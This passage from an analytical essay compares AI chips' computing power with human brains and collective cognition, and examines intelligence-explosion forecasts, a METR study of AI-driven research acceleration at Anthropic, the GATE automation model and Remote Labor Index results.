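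Hutchins called this *distributed cognition*, because the thinking is spread over several people and their instruments. The division of labour can improve without anyone designing it. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the sailors had to use a magnetic compass and add several corrections to each bearing. Over several dozen bearings, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums.

The chart lets the team do much more without changing the computing power of the sailors' brains. This is true even if some philosophers are right that a chart doesn't think. *What makes us smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) makes a similar point about political, legal and scientific institutions, saying they can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

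### Counting computers twice

People use computers to think, so a comparison between AI and human society can count the same machines on both sides. A bank's output depends on its computers, and a programmer's output may depend on AI. If we credit that output to humanity and then compare humanity with the world's chips, we count the chips twice.

Counting AI chips as part of society's computing power usually makes little difference to the comparison in operations per second. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, 30 million H100 equivalents equal 37% of society's computing power if they are left out of the human side and 27% if they are included. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, they equal about 0.4% either way.

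Double counting matters more when the comparison is about results. Suppose an engineer produces ten designs a week with a computer and only one without it, while the computer alone produces none. Removing the computer would lose nine designs and removing the engineer would lose all ten. Adding these contributions gives 19 designs, although the two together produce only ten. We can't use the FLOP/s of the engineer's brain and of the computer to decide how to divide the credit.

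Comparing chips with people who have no computers avoids the overlap, but is of little use for understanding today's economy. A more useful way to find out what AI adds is to compare what society can do with and without a given set of chips. Both cases include people, books and older computers.

AI systems also depend on society. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem relied on published mathematics as well as on OpenAI's staff. People built the factories that made the agents' chips and supplied the electricity that powered those chips. Counting the agents' FLOP/s leaves out all of this, just as counting the sailors' FLOP/s leaves out the chart.

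### What a model inherits through text

Language models get much of their ability from human writing. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ weights × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The text itself took far more computation to write. Its 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words. If a writer finishes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is:

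2.25 × 10⁸ days × 28,800 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 20,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or about 200 times if a brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s. People write much of what is on the internet faster than 1,000 words a day, which would lower the figure. But the figure excludes the research behind the text. For example, a page on the structure of DNA takes a few hours to write but draws on decades of research.

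The computation in a training run is therefore used to learn from results that people already had. The total of about 10³⁵ FLOP for human history includes the computation used to find those results, along with everything else that brains have done. The ratio between the two doesn't show that a model thinks more efficiently than humanity, just as a student who learns calculus in a year hasn't outdone Isaac Newton. Nor does it show how much computation a model would need to discover things that nobody has written down.

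Text passes on results better than it passes on skills. Henrich points out that learners see only what an expert does and have to work out the underlying skill. Henrich and colleagues give an example from Tonga, where weavers lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen, which preserved the finished weave but not the method for making it.

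Scientific papers have the same limitation, because they usually leave out failed attempts and much of the practical skill behind an experiment. A model can make up for some of this by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, but practice adds to the training compute. More computation may not be enough where only an experiment can provide the answer.

### Copying a trained model

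Machines also have a large advantage in inheritance, because developers can copy a trained model exactly, which nobody can do with a trained person. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the 500 gigabytes of the model Kimi K2.6 in a little over an hour, while a person speaking at 39 bits per second would need more than 3,000 years to convey that much data. People can copy books just as cheaply, but every reader still has to spend time learning what is in them.

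A model's training compute is also shared among its copies. If a million copies of GPT-6 Astra run at once, each copy's share is about a thousandth of the computation a brain does during an upbringing if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about a tenth if it runs at 10¹³. A society has to teach each new generation and may lose a skill when its last expert dies, but a company can keep a model's weights for as long as it has somewhere to store them.

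In Henrich's model, exact copying makes α zero, so a single copy is enough to preserve a skill. This removes the main reason a collective brain needs many members to retain its knowledge. But exact copying also makes β zero, so the formula gives no improvement however many copies there are, and they all start with the same knowledge.

The copies can still diverge if developers give them different tasks, instructions or further training, or let chance influence their answers. Like specialists in a human group, specialised copies could learn more between them, but *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests that specialisation makes a human society more likely to lose knowledge, since fewer people have each skill. Backups would largely remove that risk for AI models.

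Copying a model's weights doesn't copy the other resources it needs. Each copy running at the same time needs its own share of computing power, and a thousand copies that can design chemistry experiments may all have to wait for the same laboratory.

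## Moving from a compute ratio to a forecast of output

Computing power is an input, but forecasters usually care about outputs such as discoveries, finished work or economic growth, so they need a rule that connects the two. In the boldest forecasts, AI will soon do more thinking than all human researchers, and decades of research progress will then take only a few years.

### The argument from AI research labour

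Two essays made this idea popular in 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that AI companies would be able to run millions of automated AI researchers by about 2027. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of millions of copies of one model. He thought it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

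MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, turned the idea into an argument with numbers. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. More efficient software lets the same chips run about 10 times as many copies of a model with a given level of ability, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.
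2. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.
3. AI research effort will equal human research effort within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
4. For a decade after that, AI research effort will keep growing by at least 5-fold a year.
5. More research effort brings faster progress, though with diminishing returns.
6. Experiments, equipment and physical work will slow progress, but not enough to cancel the effect.

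MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. The two essays from 2024 also count workers, in their case millions of AI copies. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 instead compares machine operations with brain operations. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the world's AI chips already have about three times the computing power of all human researchers. The third premise would therefore already be true if that ratio measured research effort.

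MacAskill and Moorhouse use brain compute mainly to estimate how much more efficient software could become. They take Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for the brain's computation while a person grows up, and suppose that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If such a model only matched a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same reasoning now gives a factor of about 1,000, or only about 10 if a brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't regard the brain's efficiency as the limit, citing an estimate that a brain would ideally learn from 10,000 times as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime.

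The growth rate in the first premise is uncertain because its largest component is estimated from prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. Some of that fall may have come from cheaper hardware, which is already partly included in the 2.5-fold growth in computing power.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also rely on a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. In a footnote, they derive a different rule for language models, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, if effective training compute grows tenfold each year, models become only about 3.2 times as efficient to run each year, and AI research effort grows about 8-fold instead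 of 25-fold. This is still more than the 5-fold growth in the fourth premise.

One comparison puts the growth rate of AI research effort at 600 times that of human research effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Doubling times give a less dramatic comparison. At 25-fold annual growth, effort doubles in under three months, and at 4% it takes almost 18 years, about 80 times as long. The comparison also counts every gain in AI ability but measures human research mostly by the number of researchers, even though their tools improve each year too.

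"Researcher-equivalents" can also mislead. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 300 billion research hours to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in a year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or about 17 years of work by all the world's nine million researchers. But science did not advance by 17 years that year. Nobody would have spent so much effort on protein shapes, and a predicted shape is only one step towards a drug.

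The fourth premise comes from a conservative scenario in which training runs have stopped growing. In the aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year, partly because AI improves its own software. This feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the second, but the second improved the third only 1.5-fold, progress would soon level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of a loop that speeds up progress.

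### From effort to progress

The fifth premise needs a function that converts effort into progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard one from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort and A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The exponent λ is the duplication penalty. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the speed of progress. The forecast uses 0.75, so a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress about 32-fold.

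The other exponent, β, allows for ideas getting harder to find, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). MacAskill and Moorhouse report their findings as showing that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant, so each researcher contributed about a twentieth as much to growth as before. With λ at 0.75, β is 2.4, so each doubling of the level of technology makes further progress about five times as hard.

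If research effort grows by 4% a year, these exponents imply that technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which matches the recent past.

A stronger duplication penalty of 0.5 makes a simple worked example. Suppose research effort suddenly rises a thousandfold and stays there:

1,000^0.5 ≈ 32

To fit the same history, β must be 0.5 × 4% ÷ 1.25% = 1.6. Progress starts at 32 times its usual speed. After a little over three years, technology has doubled, which would normally take 55 years, and progress has slowed to about 10 times its usual speed. After ten years, it has slowed to about four times. The decade brings about 100 years of ordinary progress, whereas ignoring β would have given more than 300.

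MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly estimate that making a century of progress in a decade requires effort to rise between 600-fold and 1,000-fold. If effort grows 5-fold a year for ten years, it rises about ten-million-fold. In their model, this raises technology about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. (A later passage in their paper gives the rise in effort as ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match the growth rate.)

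The exact duplication penalty has a modest effect in this scenario. Using 0.5 and 1.6 instead of 0.75 and 2.4 reduces the years of progress by only about a fifth, because both pairs of exponents fit the same history. The penalty may also be milder for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is a fall in average ability as the profession grows. AI would avoid this fall because extra copies of a model would be as able as the first.

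A bigger worry is that the forecast extrapolates the formula far beyond any available data. Economists fitted the formula to a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold over 90 years, but the forecast applies it to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years.

### Experiments and other steps that take time

The formula treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also have to grow cells, build equipment and wait for patients to respond to drugs. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding machines to a job, applies here too. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the time spent waiting soon accounts for nearly all of a project:

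| Share of the original time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

A century of progress in a decade means an average tenfold speed-up. If nothing else about research changed, waiting would have to account for less than 10% of the time research takes now.

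MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits in a more forgiving way. They treat research effort as a product:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, which is around 70%. With physical inputs held constant, their formula requires thinking to grow about 7,000-fold over the decade, which they round up to 10,000-fold. But the formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. It implies that ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories would raise research effort almost 80,000-fold. Under Amdahl's law, the gain would be limited to 3.3-fold if waiting took up 30% of the original time. Much of the disagreement about the sixth premise is over which of these rules is closer to the truth.

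In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a third rule, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Under this rule, AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, so each further increase in their number helps less. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, and a ten-million-fold rise in effort speeds it up only about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this rule "the case no longer seems clear".

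The first of several replies to the problem of physical limits is that average progress across fields matters more than progress in the slowest one. Even if medicine made no progress, mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend mostly on thinking could advance enough to make up for it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in four days needed no laboratory. But when a field becomes very productive, its results become cheap, and people may not need proportionally more of them. The field can then shrink as a share of the economy, which gives slower fields more weight in the average.

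AI can also think faster, which is different from running more copies. Ten copies may duplicate each other's work, but one researcher who thinks ten times as fast avoids this and can finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. Faster thinking shortens only the steps that consist of thought, so an experiment that depends on growing cells still has to wait for them to grow.

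Better planning can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks of thinking followed by 50 weeks of experiments done one after another. If AI makes the thinking almost instant, the project takes 50 weeks instead of 100, a speed-up of 2. If AI also learns the same things from a quarter of the experiments, the project takes 12.5 weeks, a speed-up of 8. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing them and analysing the results.

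Simulations could replace some experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give materials science, robotics and the way drugs move through the body as examples. Where scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to trust a simulation, they would still have to check it against the real world. People, and later robots, could also build more laboratories and run more experiments at the same time, but this wouldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

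These replies make a large speed-up plausible in many fields. They don't establish a tenfold speed-up across the whole economy, because nobody has measured how much of today's waiting could be avoided with better planning.

### A measured speed-up at one company

AI already does much of the work in AI research, so we can partly measure the size of the effect there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

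METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the test results are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

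We can use the effort function to estimate AI's research effort from these figures. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast. That takes 2.2 times the research effort with a duplication penalty of 0.75, and 3.2 times with a penalty of 0.5. AI would then be adding between 1.2 and 2.2 times the effort of the company's human researchers. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition, it would have passed parity at Anthropic, at least for this kind of progress. Using METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead, AI would be adding only 0.4 to 0.7 times the human effort. The exponents also come from the whole economy, and may be different for AI research.

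The measured effect is closer to having two or three times the staff than to the much larger increase that a ratio of operations would imply. If the five leading developers' chips were divided equally among them, each company would have up to 1.6 million brain-equivalents at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, far more than the number of researchers at any of them.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. If the acceleration continues, it will be evidence for the fifth premise. The sixth premise is harder to test this way, because experiments in AI research run on computers and seldom have to wait for anything to grow. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

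### Linking compute to tasks

The economic model *GATE* links computing power to output by estimating the share of all work tasks that AI can perform after a given amount of training, rather than by dividing operations by brain compute. It measures training in effective compute, so a better algorithm counts in the same way as more chips.

The user of the model chooses the training compute at which AI can do every task, and how many orders of magnitude below that level automation begins to spread. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

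Suppose AI can already do 5% of tasks, further automation begins with training runs of 10³¹ effective FLOP, and full automation takes 10³⁶, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase across that gap automates another 19% of tasks, so a run of 10³³ brings the total to 43%.

A model can also do somewhat harder tasks if it computes for longer while working. In one of *GATE*'s examples, running a model with 100 times as much computation has the same effect as training it with ten times as much. Each such task then takes up to 100 times as much computation to run. *GATE* counts the "digital workers" on a task much as the token method counts workers, dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount one worker needs.

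This structure doesn't require a figure for the brain's computing power, although *GATE*'s suggested inputs include one derived from Carlsmith's estimate. A user who has measured how much computing a model needs for a task can enter that amount instead.

*GATE* also treats tasks as complements, so doing more of one is of limited use without the others. In an extreme case, a product requires equal amounts of every task, and AI does half of the tasks with unlimited digital workers. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, twice as many people work on each remaining task and output doubles, but if they can't move, output doesn't rise at all. At 90% automation, output can rise tenfold if everybody moves. Having a billion digital workers instead of a million wouldn't change any of these results, which follow the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. *GATE*'s own settings are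 less rigid, and users can choose how easily one task substitutes for another and whether displaced workers can change jobs.

The main weakness of *GATE* is that its date for full automation depends on a guess about how much training that would need, which nobody knows. Cotra's forecast had much the same weakness. The model also leaves out the supply of training data, new kinds of work and technological progress outside AI. It can't be used to test whether AI would bring a century of progress in a decade, because most of that progress would be outside AI.

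### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can also measure output directly by giving AI real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to a client.

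| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first figure is from Mazeika and colleagues, the next two are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last is from Anthropic.

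No hardware ratio would have predicted these results. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 11.5 hours. One H100 chip at a realistic speed does as many in 18 hours. By that measure, a single chip was already enough for the median project in October 2025, when the best agent failed at 97.5% of the projects. Over the following 13 months, the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled, while the success rate rose more than 16-fold. The ratio also can't explain differences between models released around the same time. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21% of the projects, half as many as Fable 5.2.

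The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled professional. The amount of brain computation a project takes is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

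Trends in training compute would have been a better basis for forecasting output than a compute ratio. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so it was reasonable to expect much better models within a year. But the trend couldn't be used to predict whether those models would complete 10% of the projects or 60%.

Part of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticise its work. It allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. The July success rates therefore depend on the tools and budget as well as the model, and are not strictly comparable with the first ones.

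Direct measures have other weaknesses. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with the human evaluators' 6.3%. The result also depends on which tasks researchers choose. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in which none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for the skills used in AI research.

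### Using both kinds of evidence

Direct tests are a better guide than computing power to what AI can do now and in the next year or so, because they include the effects of software, training data and tools. But they can't measure a model that doesn't exist yet, and a success rate doesn't show how much work the world's chips could do. Computing power helps estimate that amount. It can also rule out some forecasts, such as those that require more chips or electricity than anyone could supply.

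As a rough calculation, $150 buys 3.75 million output tokens at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, ignoring input costs. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 500 million tokens per second with a smaller model working on long texts. At that speed, and with 3.75 million tokens per project, they could attempt about 11.5 million freelance projects a day. Clients would accept about 4.7 million of these at a success rate of 41.3%.

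Fable 5.2 probably needs more computation per token, so the real number would be lower, and there may not be that many clients. The calculation still shows that the number of projects AI can attempt can be estimated from the chips, and the number it can complete from the test results. So far, people would also be needed to find the 6.8 million failures.
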